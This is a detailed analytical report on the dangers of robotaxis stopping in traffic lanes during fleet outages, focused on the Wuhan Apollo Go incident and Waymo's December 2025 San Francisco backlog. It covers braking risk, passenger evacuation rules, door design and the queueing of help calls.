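| 0 s | 0.03% | 0.03% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| 0.5 s | 0.92% | 0.92% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 1.0 s | 8.06% | 8.74% | 1.13% | 1.13% |
| 1.5 s | 27.44% | 46.65% | 6.24% | 7.19% |
| 2.0 s | 49.04% | 73.09% | 19.12% | 34.96% |
| 2.5 s | 65.13% | 86.09% | 37.44% | 82.63% |

The lower rows matter most. American road designers assume that a driver needs 2.5 seconds to notice a hazard and react. One study that Brettin and colleagues cite found that 2 seconds is enough for the vast majority of drivers.

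If two cars travel at the same speed and brake equally hard, the one behind needs a gap at least as long as the distance it covers during its driver's reaction time. At 50 km/h with a 2-second reaction time, that distance is 28 metres. The 49% figure therefore mostly reflects how many of the recorded drivers were following more closely than that. Even with both cars braking harder, at 6.5 m/s², and a reaction time of 1 second, the intelligent driver model produced collisions in 10.25% of scenes.

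The sudden braking columns are more dependable. In the original intelligent driver model, the desired gap grows when the follower is closing in on the car ahead. The formula printed in this study has a fixed distance of 5 metres in place of the difference in speed. If the simulation used that formula, its drivers would have underreacted to a car stopping in front of them, and the rates in those columns would be too high.

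The team judged severity from standards and crash research and did not simulate injuries. The impact speed on this road could reach 50 km/h. An industry guideline assigns at least its lowest injury class to front and rear impacts above roughly 4 to 10 km/h, so the hazard is too serious to dismiss. Being hit from behind by a heavy truck would be much worse for anyone in the car. Even an empty car is dangerous, because the impact can hurt the truck driver or push the car onto a sidewalk. If the truck stops in time, the vehicle behind it may still hit the truck.

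These percentages are not crash rates. Many of the scenes are nearly identical because they come from the same pair of vehicles filmed over several seconds, and the simulation doesn't account for how often connections fail or how often someone is following closely when they do. It covers one stretch of road and leaves out swerving and automatic emergency braking, which would prevent or soften some of these collisions. It also counts only collisions from behind, which makes gentle braking look safer than it is, because a car that brakes gently is more likely to hit something in front.

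The largest difference from Wuhan is that the simulated car has no automation. With no driver and no system to steer it, it can do almost nothing but brake in its lane. An Apollo Go car has other options, so it lacks that justification for braking there. The result for the vehicle behind still applies, since the reason the car in front braked makes no difference to the driver following it. Press accounts say Lu's car stopped "abruptly" and Zhou's "suddenly", which suggests hard braking in at least two cases, but passengers are poor judges of this and Baidu has released no braking data.

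### The risk that builds up afterwards

Gentle braking helps the drivers who are close behind when the car stops. Everyone who arrives later faces a stationary obstacle, however smoothly it came to rest. The distance they need to stop is

*vt* + *v*²/(2*a*)

where *v* is speed, *t* reaction time and *a* the rate of braking. The first term is the distance covered before the driver brakes, and the second is the braking distance. At 80 km/h, or 22.2 metres per second, with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and firm braking at 6 m/s² on a dry road, the two terms are 33 and 41 metres, or about 75 metres in total. With the road designers' 2.5 seconds and the 3.41 m/s² from the simulation, the total is about 128 metres.

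A driver with a clear view of flashing hazard lights has far more room than this. The danger is greatest when another vehicle blocks the view. Suppose a car swerves around the robotaxi 25 metres short of it, and the next driver is 25 metres behind that car. If the swerving car is 5 metres long, the next driver first sees the robotaxi from 55 metres away. At 80 km/h, with the quicker reaction and firm braking, the driver would still hit it at about 55 km/h. At 65 km/h, the driver would stop with less than a metre to spare. The SUV driver who hit a robotaxi in Wuhan described this sequence, at somewhat over 65 km/h. The actual distances are unknown, but his account is plausible.

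The longer the car stands there, the more drivers have to avoid it. If 1,000 vehicles an hour use the blocked lane, a moderate flow for an urban expressway, 250 have to brake or change lanes in the first 15 minutes. In two hours, about as long as Lu waited, 2,000 do.

Suppose, for illustration, that one approach in 100,000 ends in a collision. The chance that someone hits a given car is then 0.25% after 15 minutes and about 2% after two hours. A hundred such cars left for two hours would face 200,000 approaches and an expected two collisions. If crews removed every car within 15 minutes, the expected number would be 0.25. There are signs of at least three collisions in Wuhan, but they can't confirm the assumed rate because some cars stood on slower streets and nobody has published traffic counts or how long each car stayed in its lane.

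The actual risk would not grow linearly. A queue behind the car slows new arrivals, and police can close the lane. Later in the evening there are fewer vehicles, but they drive faster. The arithmetic is still useful for distinguishing two ways to reduce the danger. Pulling over lowers the risk from each approaching vehicle, and clearing the road quickly reduces how many vehicles approach. When an outage stops a hundred cars, clearing them quickly is harder than having them pull over, so where they stop matters more than it would in a single breakdown.

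### Stops that caused trouble elsewhere

*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) reviews public reports of automated vehicles that got in people's way. Its table has 11 entries, mostly from San Francisco and Austin. Seven involve a vehicle that stopped or stood where it obstructed others, including a food delivery robot that blocked a fire truck. The other four describe failures such as driving at night without headlights or driving away from police officers.

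The closest parallel to Wuhan happened in San Francisco's North Beach neighborhood in 2023, when about ten robotaxis stopped at once, close together in travel lanes, and blocked narrow streets. Tandon and colleagues recommend that failing cars pull over to a safe area before stopping, and Zhu recommended the same for Wuhan. But if every car in a failing fleet heads for the nearest exit, the first arrivals may block it for the rest, a problem that a car planning only for itself would miss. Smith noticed in pictures of the December 2025 jams that some Waymo cars were blocking others.

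Pulling over isn't always enough. During severe weather in Austin, several robotaxis pulled over in places that partly blocked traffic, including a ramp. In another case in the review, a human driver hit a pedestrian, and an automated vehicle then dragged the pedestrian. The review treats this as a harmful stop, but the vehicle was moving when it dragged the pedestrian. The case is better evidence that a car should stay where it is after a collision until it is clear that nobody is underneath.

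The most serious setting was a mass shooting in Austin that killed three people and sent 14 to hospital. A stationary robotaxi blocked an ambulance on its way to the scene. The review does not establish that the delay made anyone's injuries worse, but it shows why a stop can be dangerous even without a collision. The formulas above leave out this danger.

Tandon and colleagues trace each incident to perception, planning or control, mostly from news reports and public hearings. They didn't have the vehicles' logs, so these labels are educated guesses. They also acknowledge that their sample is small and that reporting is inconsistent. News outlets rarely cover a robotaxi that stops safely on a shoulder, so the review can show how stops go wrong but not how often.

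### The dispute over the Wuhan stops

The industry insider who attributed the Wuhan stops to a safety self-check saw them as a protective strategy. Zhu, the Tongji University professor, told Wang that the cars should ideally have been able to pull over instead of stopping in active lanes.

The insider and Zhu could both be right, since the insider was explaining why the cars stopped and Zhu was discussing where. A self-check that ends a trip after a serious fault is a sound design. Whether it was acceptable to stop in the fast lane of an elevated road depends on what the cars could still do.

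If the cars lost only their connection, the in-lane stops are hard to defend. The cars could still detect their surroundings, steer and brake, so they could have pulled onto a free shoulder. Some stretches of elevated road may have had no usable shoulder, but there a car could have continued to the next exit. The best defense is that the software may not have identified the fault as limited to the connection, and there is good reason not to move a car across two lanes of trucks when its sensors may be failing. But distinguishing a lost connection from failed sensors is a basic part of establishing what still works.

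If the driving systems themselves had failed, stopping in the lane under a simple backup system may have been the best each car could do. But one fault would then have disabled the driving systems of about a hundred cars in an evening, which would be a different problem for Baidu. Most of the evidence suggests that the link failed instead, which makes Zhu's criticism the stronger position.

The car news site Carscoops, however, wrote that the outage left cars stranded both in traffic lanes and on shoulders. If some cars did reach a shoulder on their own, the fleet was capable of pulling over, and either the others could not get there or their software rated the move too risky. But Carscoops gives no numbers, and someone may have moved the cars found on shoulders. The Shanghai plan requires cars to store data on steering, braking, faults and remote commands covering the 90 seconds before a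 minimal risk maneuver and the 30 seconds after. Comparable data from Wuhan would show whether the cars' software searched for a way out of their lanes.

The dispute also bears on whether the cars should have been called Level 4. In 2025, the year before the outage, Smith wrote that he did not know what an Apollo Go car would do if its remote drivers failed to respond. He argued that Level 4 was the right label if the system could reach a minimal risk condition on its own, but that Level 3 was arguably more accurate if the car would wait in an unreasonably dangerous position. Level 3 requires a person to be ready to take over. He similarly asked whether Waymo's cars would pause in an active lane "in a way that a human driver would not".

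Whether the Wuhan cars passed this test again depends on what failed. A human driver might well stop in the fast lane if the steering failed, but would keep driving if their phone lost its signal. So if only the link failed, the cars that stopped in fast lanes fell short of Level 4 on Smith's reading.

Baidu could reply that the levels describe what a system is designed to do, and that one bad evening does not change the design. It could also point to SAE J3016, the engineering standard that defines the levels, which describes a minimal risk condition as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The standard sets no upper limit on the remaining risk, so a car stopped in a fast lane can arguably meet that description. Smith himself calls the concept "rather hopelessly confused", although its typical example has always been a stop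 on the shoulder or elsewhere outside an active lane. He has pushed for four years to limit the remaining risk in the definition, so that some stops would be too dangerous to count. The Shanghai plan already comes close to this, since it defines the minimal risk condition as a state in which the risk of an accident is acceptable, a test that a car standing unprotected in the fast lane of a ring road for two hours would probably not meet.

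## Deciding whether passengers stay in the car or get out

Being able to open the door helps a stranded passenger only if there is somewhere safe to stand outside. In the middle lane of an elevated road, traffic passes on both sides, there is no footway, and there is a drop beyond the parapet. Passengers who stay in the car risk being hit from behind, but getting out exposes them to the same traffic without a seat belt or car body to protect them.

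The Wuhan passengers who stayed inside for fear of the traffic were probably right to do so, at least at first. A passenger who gets out in the left-hand lane of three has to cross two lanes. If each lane is 3.5 metres wide and the passenger walks at 1.2 metres per second, crossing takes about six seconds, and a car at 80 km/h covers about 130 metres in that time. If each lane carries 1,000 vehicles an hour, one passes every 3.6 seconds on average, so a long enough gap in both lanes at once is rare. Without one, the passenger would have to pause on the line between the lanes, in the dark.

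### What Chinese law requires

The main Chinese rule is Article 68 of the Road Traffic Safety Law. The National People's Congress' English text, *Law of the People's Republic of China on Road Traffic Safety* (2015), requires people in a car that breaks down on an expressway to "quickly move to the curb on the right side" or to the emergency lane, and to report to the traffic police. The legislature has since amended the law, most recently in April 2021, according to a Chinese copy hosted by Tsinghua University.

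It is unclear whether Article 68 covers Wuhan's ring roads. The article is in the law's section on motorways (*gaosu gonglu*), while the ring roads are mostly urban expressways (*chengshi kuaisulu*). Chinese law distinguishes the two, although English uses "expressway" for both.

The closest link between the two is Article 85 of the law's Implementing Regulations (2004), under which the authorities manage traffic safety on urban expressways "by reference to" the provisions of "this section". Read literally, "this section" means the section of the Regulations that contains Article 85. That section sets speeds and following distances and bans stopping in a lane, but it has no rule on evacuating a car. The phrase could be read more broadly to take in Article 68 of the law, because the Regulations exist to carry out the law and the sections containing the two articles have the same title. A court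 might accept that argument, but the text is inconclusive.

Even where Article 68 clearly applies, it specifies where occupants must go but not how to get there safely. It makes no exception for a car in the middle or fast lane, so a passenger who followed it exactly might have to walk across moving traffic.

A 2026 draft revision of China's road traffic safety law would remove most of the doubt about ring roads. Article 65 covers breakdowns on any road and requires occupants to go to a safe location if the car is hard to move, according to Newly Possible's unofficial translation, *Road Traffic Safety Law of the People's Republic of China (Revised Draft)*. Article 83, on motorways, adds "other safe places" to the shoulder and the emergency lane as places for occupants to go, which would leave room for judgment on an elevated road.

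But the draft also creates a new problem for robotaxis. The current Article 68 requires the people in the car to move themselves, whereas the draft's Article 83 requires the driver to move the passengers. A robotaxi has no driver, and the draft's chapter on automated vehicles doesn't assign this duty to anyone else. The chapter requires manufacturers to supply emergency manuals and videos to owners and managers, but not to passengers.

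### What road authorities abroad advise

National Highways, which runs England's motorways and main trunk roads, covers the case that Article 68 leaves out. Its *Driving on motorways* advises drivers to leave at the next exit if they can, and otherwise to stop as far left as possible, since Britain drives on the left. Everyone should then get out on the side away from traffic and wait behind a safety barrier, watching for sudden drops. If the car cannot reach the left lane or a place of relative safety, and getting out is unsafe, they should stay inside with seat belts and hazard lights on and call the police immediately.

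Calling the emergency services matters as much as wearing a seat belt. National Highways says they can alert it so that it can close lanes and send a traffic officer. Its advice to stay inside therefore assumes that someone will soon stop the traffic. If no one closes the lane, an inattentive driver could still hit the car with the passenger inside.

*高速道路における緊急時の3原則*, a leaflet on motorway emergencies from Japan's National Police Agency, warns people not to stay in the car, because following vehicles often hit stationary cars and kill those inside. It also tells them not to stand on the road, but to get outside the guardrail. The procedure starts with stopping on the shoulder, from which people can reach the guardrail without crossing a lane, and British advice there is also to get out. The leaflet conflicts with British advice only if it is applied to a car stuck in a traffic lane, which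 its short list of steps does not cover.

Hong Kong's advice is closer to Britain's. In its *Guidelines on Handling Procedures when Vehicles stop on Roads due to Breakdown*, the Transport Department allows drivers to help passengers out when it is safe and tells them to keep off the carriageway. It warns against stopping in the rightmost lane, which is the fast lane in Hong Kong.

### Was "stay belted" the right instruction?

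The screen in one Wuhan car displayed a request to stay inside with the seat belt fastened. In the middle lane of a ring road, the British advice would be to do this and also call the police at once. The available accounts of the Wuhan messages do not mention a prompt to call the police.

The same message is too cautious for a car stopped at a curb. The car of the passenger who saw it had apparently stopped on an ordinary city street. A few passengers' accounts can't establish that Apollo Go displayed the same text in every stopped car, but if it did, it ignored the most important fact about each one, which is where the car had stopped.

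For collisions, *Breakdowns and incidents* in Britain's Highway Code tells road users to move uninjured people to a place of relative safety, but to leave injured people in the vehicle unless they are in immediate danger (rule 283). An operator therefore has to find out whether anyone is hurt before repeating or withdrawing an instruction to stay in the car.

### How a false arrival time distorts the choice

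The danger of getting out comes mostly in the first minute, while the danger of staying grows with every vehicle that approaches. Let *c* be the risk of getting out and waiting outside, *h* the risk per minute of staying inside, and *T* the number of minutes until someone makes the road safe. Getting out is the better choice when

*c* < *h* × *T*

A passenger can roughly estimate *c* and *h* by watching the traffic, but has to rely on the operator for *T*. If the operator's estimate is far too short, staying looks much safer than it is.

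Nobody has measured the risks of staying in the car or getting out in Wuhan, but the figures used earlier for rear impacts can illustrate the choice. With 1,000 vehicles an hour in the blocked lane and one collision per 100,000 approaches, the risk of staying is 1% an hour. If getting out carries a risk of 0.5%, weighted for the greater harm a car does to a pedestrian than to a belted passenger, the two risks are equal at 30 minutes. A passenger who expects help in five minutes would stay, because the risk over that time is only 0.08%. If help actually takes 90 minutes, the risk of staying is 1.5%, three times that of getting out. With heavier traffic or more lanes to cross, getting out could carry a risk of 3%, and staying would be the better choice even for two hours.

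Repeated promises make the error worse. If an agent says every ten minutes that a specialist has already set out, the passenger has a new reason each time to wait a little longer. Each decision to wait seems sensible, but together they can keep the passenger in a traffic lane for an hour and a half, about as long as Zhou waited. The app also kept showing trips as running normally, according to Internet Info Agency (2026), a trade news site, so passengers had even less reason to expect a long wait.

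The most harmful effect was probably a delay in calling the police. Passengers can ask the police to close the lane, which makes both staying in the car and leaving it safer. If Lu and Luka had been told at first that no crew was available, they might have called much sooner. With about a hundred cars stopped, the police might still have been slow to reach them, but would have known where the occupied cars were.

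An operator that has no arrival time can admit this and give clear instructions in the same message, such as "We do not know when our staff will arrive. Keep your belt on and call 110 now." (110 is the police number in China.) The instructions address the reasonable concern that the admission might frighten people into the road. If the operator instead promises five minutes and the passenger waits longer, the passenger is less likely to trust the next instruction, including one to stay inside.

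### A decision table

The table below applies the British and Chinese advice to a driverless car, assuming traffic keeps to the right, as in China. "Released" means the door is unlocked and opens from inside and outside. The two British pages do not cover fire in a broken-down car, so the fire rows are based on the judgment that smoke in a cabin can kill within minutes.

| Stopping place and traffic | Smoke or fire | Passenger | Message | Door | Who acts first |
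|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curb, slow traffic | No | Can walk | "You can get out on the sidewalk side." | Curb side released | Passenger |
| Curb, slow traffic | No | Needs help | "Stay seated while we find someone to help you out." | Curb side released | Operator finds a helper |
| Shoulder, fast traffic | No | Can walk | "Get out on the right. Wait behind the barrier, if the ground there is safe, and well back from the car." | Right side released | Passenger |
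| Shoulder, fast traffic | No | Needs help | "Keep your belt on. We are calling the police." | Right side released | Operator calls police |
| Right-hand lane beside a free shoulder, fast traffic | No | Can walk | "Check the shoulder for vehicles. Get out on the right and keep going to the barrier." | Right side released | Passenger |
| Right-hand lane with no shoulder, or any passenger there who needs help | No | Any | "Keep your belt on. Call 110 now." | Closed, but passenger can open it | Operator calls police |
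| Middle or fast lane, traffic moving | No | Any | "Keep your belt on. Do not step into traffic. Call 110 now." | Closed, but passenger can open it | Operator calls police; passenger does if the link is down |
| Middle or fast lane, police holding traffic | No | Any | "Follow the officer's instructions." | Released on the officer's side | Police |
| Curb or shoulder | Yes | Can walk | "Get out now, away from traffic. Move away from the car." | All released | Passenger |
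| Any traffic lane | Yes | Can walk | "Get out now. Watch for traffic and head for the nearest safe edge." | All released | Passenger; operator calls fire service and police |
| Anywhere | Yes | Needs help | To people nearby, over a loudspeaker: "Someone inside needs help getting out." | All released | Nearest person who can reach the door safely; operator calls fire service |

On an elevated road, passengers cannot follow the advice to wait behind the barrier if there is a drop on the other side. They might stand against the parapet, well back from the car, or walk to a nearby emergency bay. The Highway Code warns that hard shoulders protect people less than other refuges because they are so close to fast traffic. If the shoulder is too narrow to stand clear of the car, staying in the car with seat belts on until police close the next lane may be safer.

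Stopped traffic beside the car does not make it safe to get out, because the queue may start moving again or a motorcycle may come between the lanes. The police row therefore applies only when an officer is holding the traffic back.

A car may be unable to detect which lane it is in, especially if a positioning fault caused the stop. In that case, the best default on a fast road is the middle-lane message, with a prompt to get out if there is smoke. If the car is on the shoulder, the passenger stays inside longer than necessary, but telling a passenger in a middle lane to get out could send them into moving traffic.

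### Doors

Locking the doors in a middle lane would prevent a frightened passenger or a small child from stepping out. But it would trap people if the operator didn't notice smoke in time, or if the unlock command never arrived. A door that stays closed but can always be opened by an adult is a better compromise. The first pull on the handle could trigger a warning about approaching traffic, and the second could open the door. If the car's side sensors have failed, the first pull should still trigger the warning.

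An electric latch also needs a mechanical backup that works without power. The backup has to be easy to find in the dark and work from the back seats, where robotaxi passengers usually sit. Emergency responders need a way in from outside as well. The Wuhan outage provides little evidence about this part of the design, because the cars seem to have had power. Their screens worked and hazard lights flashed on some of them, so a door that opened by button that evening might not open with a dead battery.

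Which door to release depends on the lane. Article 77 of the Implementing Regulations forbids passengers from getting out on the left side in a motor vehicle lane. This rule works for a car at a right-hand curb, but in the fast lane the right-hand door opens towards traffic and the left-hand door towards the central barrier. Telling passengers to use the right-hand door is therefore safe only when that side faces a shoulder or curb. Sending them out on the left in the fast lane may not be safe either, since there may be no room to stand there.

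Someone also has to shut the door after passengers get out. Waymo had to pay DoorDash couriers to close doors that passengers had left open, because its cars could not close them, according to Fortune's Chinese edition. On a ring road, an open door narrows the next lane and may keep the car from moving after its software recovers. A powered door could close itself once its sensors detect that the doorway is clear.

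### Messages without the backend

An interior camera lets an agent check whether anyone is still in the car and whether they are hurt or struggling with a seat belt. A voice link lets the passenger ask questions. Neither helps if the connection is down or no agent is free.

The car therefore needs stored messages that it can select without help. It can use its map position, the speed of passing traffic, its seat belt sensors and a smoke detector to pick a row from the table. When the link is down, the screen should remove any backend arrival estimate, because the car cannot update it. The screen should also show the police number, the road, the direction of travel, the nearest exit and the vehicle number, so that passengers can report their location from their own phones.

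Current rules only touch on this problem. China has published the final text of its first mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, GB 44721-2026, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to TechNode, the standard's subjects include human-machine interaction, user notices and remote assistance, any of which could affect what passengers see during a failure.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added requirements for cars that park themselves at up to 30 km/h. Before the parking system switches on or off, the car must check its operating conditions, including, where relevant, whether the place is suitable for getting in or out. These requirements cover parking areas, not a taxi on a ring road, and the check applies in normal operation, but a similar check could help a robotaxi decide whether to tell passengers to stay or get out.

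### Warning signs with no driver to place them

A car can switch on its own hazard lights, but placing a warning sign is harder because the sign has to stand well behind the car. On ordinary roads, Article 60 of the Implementing Regulations requires a sign 50 to 100 metres behind a car that is blocking traffic and hard to move. On motorways, Article 68 of the law raises the distance to more than 150 metres.

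The difference matters on a ring road because a slow-reacting driver at 80 km/h needs 128 metres to stop, as calculated earlier. A driver who reacts only on reaching the sign can stop in time if it is 150 metres from the car, but not if it is 100 metres away.

Passengers should not place the sign. Walking 150 metres takes about two minutes each way, and passengers stopped in a middle lane would have to walk through traffic. National Highways tells even drivers not to put a warning triangle on a motorway. Police or a field crew would have to place the sign instead, since they can slow or stop the traffic first. A lit sign on the car's roof would be visible over other cars, though not over a truck, but it would give less advance warning than a sign placed down the road.

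Reflective vests are a cheaper aid. British advice is to put on high-visibility clothing if it is within easy reach, and an operator could keep vests in a seat-back pocket. A vest makes it safer to wait on a shoulder, but crossing two fast lanes at night is still unsafe.

### Passengers who need more time or help

The three-second crossing at the start of this section assumes a healthy adult walking alone. Someone with a cane or a small child might plausibly walk at 0.8 metres per second and take more than four seconds to cross one lane. A car at 80 km/h covers nearly 100 metres in that time. A parent with two children must also unbuckle them and keep hold of both beside the road. Article 64 of the Road Traffic Safety Law requires guardians or other responsible people to guide preschool children on roads. An evacuation message should therefore tell adults to unbuckle children last and hold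 on to them before opening the door.

National Highways advises drivers who can't follow its usual instructions because of a disability to stay belted with their hazard lights on and call the police. The same advice makes sense for a wheelchair user in a robotaxi, but only if the operator knows to send help to that car early. An app could ask about such needs at booking and store the answer in the car during the trip, so that the crew could still see it if an outage cut off access to the backend.

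Many deaf passengers can't use a voice-only emergency button. Britain has an emergency text service, but National Highways recommends registering for it before the journey, which someone already stuck in a traffic lane can no longer do. A robotaxi's screen should offer text chat from the start and, where emergency services accept texts, a way to text them directly.

Tandon and colleagues note that passengers with visual impairments may need sound or touch to find and enter an automated vehicle, and that simpler instructions may help those with cognitive disabilities. Getting out in an emergency is harder than getting in. A blind passenger needs to hear which side is safe and how far away the barrier is. An instruction to "exit right" is not enough if a parapet or a parked truck blocks the way. The review's example of construction equipment blocking a wheelchair ramp shows why passengers must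 be able to reply, since the car's system may classify a blocked path as clear.

Passengers who don't read Chinese need the same instructions in a language they understand. The car can get the passenger's language from the booking app and store the spoken messages before the trip starts. A picture of a fastened belt or an arrow pointing to the correct door would also help. But "stay in unless you see smoke" is hard to draw, so the car should say it aloud as well.

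## Answering calls when many cars stop at once

Stored messages can cover the first minutes of a breakdown. After that, a passenger needs a person who can ask whether anyone is hurt, give an honest estimate of when help will come, and send help. Most of the passengers who described the evening of 31 March had trouble reaching one, and those who got through received promises the company could not keep.

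### The help channels and what they share

An Apollo Go passenger in Wuhan had at least five ways to ask for help: the SOS button, a call from the rear-seat screen, customer service in the app, the company's 400 phone number, and the police on 110. These channels protect passengers well only if they fail independently. The table shows how such channels usually work, though Baidu may route some differently.

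| Channel | Network | Who answers | If the car loses its link | If all the company's agents are busy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOS button | Car's mobile link | Company agents | Fails | Passenger waits, unless the button has its own staff |
| Screen call | Car's mobile link | Company agents | Fails | Passenger waits |
| App | Passenger's phone and the company's servers | Company agents | Works if the servers are up | Passenger waits |
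| 400 hotline | Passenger's phone | Company agents | Works | Passenger waits |
| Police (110) | Passenger's phone | Police | Works | Works |

The first four channels probably all lead to the same group of people, so a passenger who gives up on the screen and tries the app, then the hotline, may be joining the same queue three times. Only the police are independent of the company, and they also have to handle the city's other emergencies.

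The operator can also call the passenger. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses robotaxi passenger services in the state, that its Rider Support team contacts riders when a car's software detects an interrupted trip. In a mass outage, this lets the company choose whom to call first, instead of answering passengers in an order that depends on who dialed soonest or redialed most.

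### Three jobs

When cars stop, remote staff have to talk to passengers, send guidance to any cars that can still receive it, and dispatch field crews. A delay in one job can hold up the others, especially if the same people do all three.

American robotaxi companies described their remote support in letters to Senator Edward Markey in early 2026. Tesla's remote operators talk to riders over an audio link and also send guidance to the cars. Waymo's senior Event Response Team handles collisions, speaks to police and riders, and arranges towing. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, monitors its remote staff's workload. If it is too high, Zoox puts fewer cars into service, brings in more staff or transfers work to another center. These are the companies' own accounts, and Waymo declined to give Markey its ratio of remote staff to cars.

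With twice as many phone agents, Apollo Go could have answered calls sooner, but if it had no more crews to send, passengers would have been stranded on the road just as long. Agents could still have referred callers to the police sooner.

### A queue of a hundred callers

Suppose 100 passengers call at the same moment, each call takes six minutes, and agents answer in order. Ten agents take the first ten callers at once, the next ten after six minutes, and so on. With *n* callers, *c* agents and *s* minutes per call, the last caller waits

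*s* × (⌈*n*/*c*⌉ − 1)

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. For ten agents this is 6 × 9, or 54 minutes, and the mean wait is 27. With 34 agents, 34 callers wait no time, 34 wait six minutes and 32 wait twelve, so the mean is about six minutes.

Ten agents would be plenty on a normal day. Suppose the fleet generates 30 calls an hour, at random and independent times, and three of the ten agents are busy on average. By Erlang's standard queueing formula, a caller then has about a one in 860 chance of having to wait. A manager might well cut the team after seeing those figures. The chance of 100 calls arriving within the same six minutes is practically zero in this model, but only because it assumes that cars fail independently. When the cars share a server, a software version or a power grid, one fault can produce all 100 calls.

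Keeping 34 agents on duty every day would solve the problem, but it would be very expensive because they would be idle more than 90% of the time. The table shows how some cheaper ways to shorten the queue would affect the same 100 calls, assuming that 30 of the callers are on fast roads and 40 others are at a curb.

| Arrangement | Longest wait | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|
| Ten agents, in order of calling | 54 min | 27 min |
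| Ten agents who also spend four minutes per call booking a crew | 90 min | 45 min |
| Ten agents, fast roads first | 12 min on fast roads, 54 min elsewhere | 6 min on fast roads, 36 min elsewhere |
| Ten agents, with an automatic message that satisfies the 40 callers at a curb | 30 min | 15 min for the other 60 |
| Ten agents, joined by 24 more after 12 minutes | 24 min | 14 min |
| Ten agents, joined by 24 more after 30 minutes | 36 min | 22 min |
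| 34 agents from the start | 12 min | 6 min |

Triage by location shifts waiting from people in traffic lanes to people at curbs, which is worthwhile because each extra minute is much more dangerous in a fast lane. The average wait over all 100 callers remains 27 minutes. The operator needs to know where each caller is before anyone answers the call. It can use the car's last reported position, even if the car has since lost its connection, and match a hotline caller to a car by the phone number on the booking.

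Automatic messages reduce the number of calls that agents have to answer. A passenger at a curb who hears that it is safe to get out and that there will be no charge may not need to wait for an agent. Anyone who is hurt must still be able to reach a person, so the message should offer a way to stay on the line.

Borrowed staff help most if they start early, as the last rows of the table show. They also need training beforehand. According to Waymo's letter to Markey, its agents can use only the tools they are certified for, so a colleague from another department could probably talk to passengers but not advise cars. It makes sense for borrowed staff to answer the phones while certified agents handle the cars.

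The example leaves out repeat calls. If every passenger calls a second time to ask where the promised specialist is, ten agents have two hours of work instead of one. A false arrival time therefore lengthens the queue as well as misleading the caller. But some of the cars may have been empty, and the passengers in Wuhan did not all call at once. Nobody has published how many agents Apollo Go had that evening or how long its calls took, so the 54 minutes is not an estimate of anyone's wait in Wuhan.

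### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

The best-documented overload of this kind happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. According to Fortune (2025), a fire at a Pacific Gas and Electric substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the utility's customers in the city. Many traffic lights went dark.

Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, but remote assistants fell behind on the cars' requests for confirmation, and each car that sent a request waited at the intersection until someone answered. Waymo explained in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a blog post published days after the power cut, that it had introduced these checks out of caution in its early days, when its fleet was smaller.

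Waymo gave the CPUC a fuller account on 30 January. Some traffic lights were out as early as noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble with them. At about 17:00, requests rose well above normal and answers slowed. At about 17:55, the company suspended its service and began parking cars or calling them back to depots. It resumed service the next day, except in areas still without power.

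Between noon and 23:00, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They logged 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which the car could not proceed without outside help, or nearly two per car. *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), by the local public broadcaster KQED, and the county transportation authority (SFCTA)'s summary of a March hearing both wrongly give this figure as the number of cars. In more than 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, people had to retrieve it. Waymo warned that the total includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion. It did not publish how long the stops lasted, so the total does not distinguish a two-minute pause from an hour-long stop in the middle of an intersection.

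The backlog tied up San Francisco's 911 dispatchers. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written with the police, fire and emergency management departments, counts 42 reported incidents involving automated vehicles between 14:00 and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Between about 15:00 and 20:00, dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The mayor eventually contacted the company directly.

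Three of the incidents directly affected the fire department. A Waymo car was blocking traffic when the first crew reached the substation fire at 14:20. Another stopped an ambulance responding to a 17:14 call. Staff rang the hotline at 17:28 and 17:55, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. A third car blocked a fire engine's route through Chinatown. A dispatcher called at 17:43 to have it moved and was still on hold ten minutes later. The backlog can explain the second and third cases, but the first happened more than two hours before the surge in requests that Waymo described.

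The hotline delays are the clearest example of one overload delaying two jobs. According to SFCTA, Waymo said at the March hearing that the surge in requests from cars also slowed answers on the hotline. Even counting time on hold, the dispatchers' 31 calls averaged five minutes each, which would take up about half of one person's time over five hours. A few people with no other duties could have answered nearly all of them immediately.

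### Why the backlog formed

The available numbers don't clearly support the obvious explanation, that Waymo had too few remote assistants. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 on duty worldwide at any time, for 3,000 cars, though KQED reported this as the number Waymo employs. If all 7,000 crossings had happened within two hours and each had needed a confirmation, the assistants would have received about 58 requests a minute. Waymo told Markey that an answer normally takes "a matter of seconds". At 30 seconds per answer, about 29 agents could keep up, fewer than the 70 on duty if December's staffing was similar.

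So either far fewer than 70 agents were free to handle these requests, or the requests took much longer than usual, or the company's system distributed them badly. The first is quite possible, because the same agents serve Waymo's other cities and some may not have had the right certificate. The requests may also have taken longer, because a dark intersection jammed with cars is harder to judge than an ordinary obstacle.

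Smith suspected the third explanation within three days of the power cut, before Waymo published its own. Elsewhere in the industry, he had seen inadequate systems for assessing, queuing, assigning and reassigning requests when staff have more than they can handle. He argued that a poor system can make delays spiral beyond what a shortage of staff alone would cause.

This can happen when cars block one another. If five robotaxis are stopped nose to tail at a dark intersection, each waiting for an answer, answering the front car first lets all five move up. Answering the last car first doesn't help, because it has no room to move, and by the time it does, the answer may be out of date and the car has to send another request. A system that treats the five requests as unrelated has a one in five chance of answering the front car first. Smith pointed out that some cars may have to be freed before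 others, which is difficult if the operator's software treats each car as independent. The same applies to passengers' calls, because the caller who has waited longest may not be in the car that is holding up the rest.

Smith also considered whether the power cut had taken down the mobile network, leaving the cars unable to receive advice, or whether the cars had rejected the advice, as Waymo's cars can when their software classifies it as unsafe. Waymo's account of a backlog makes both explanations less likely to be the main cause.

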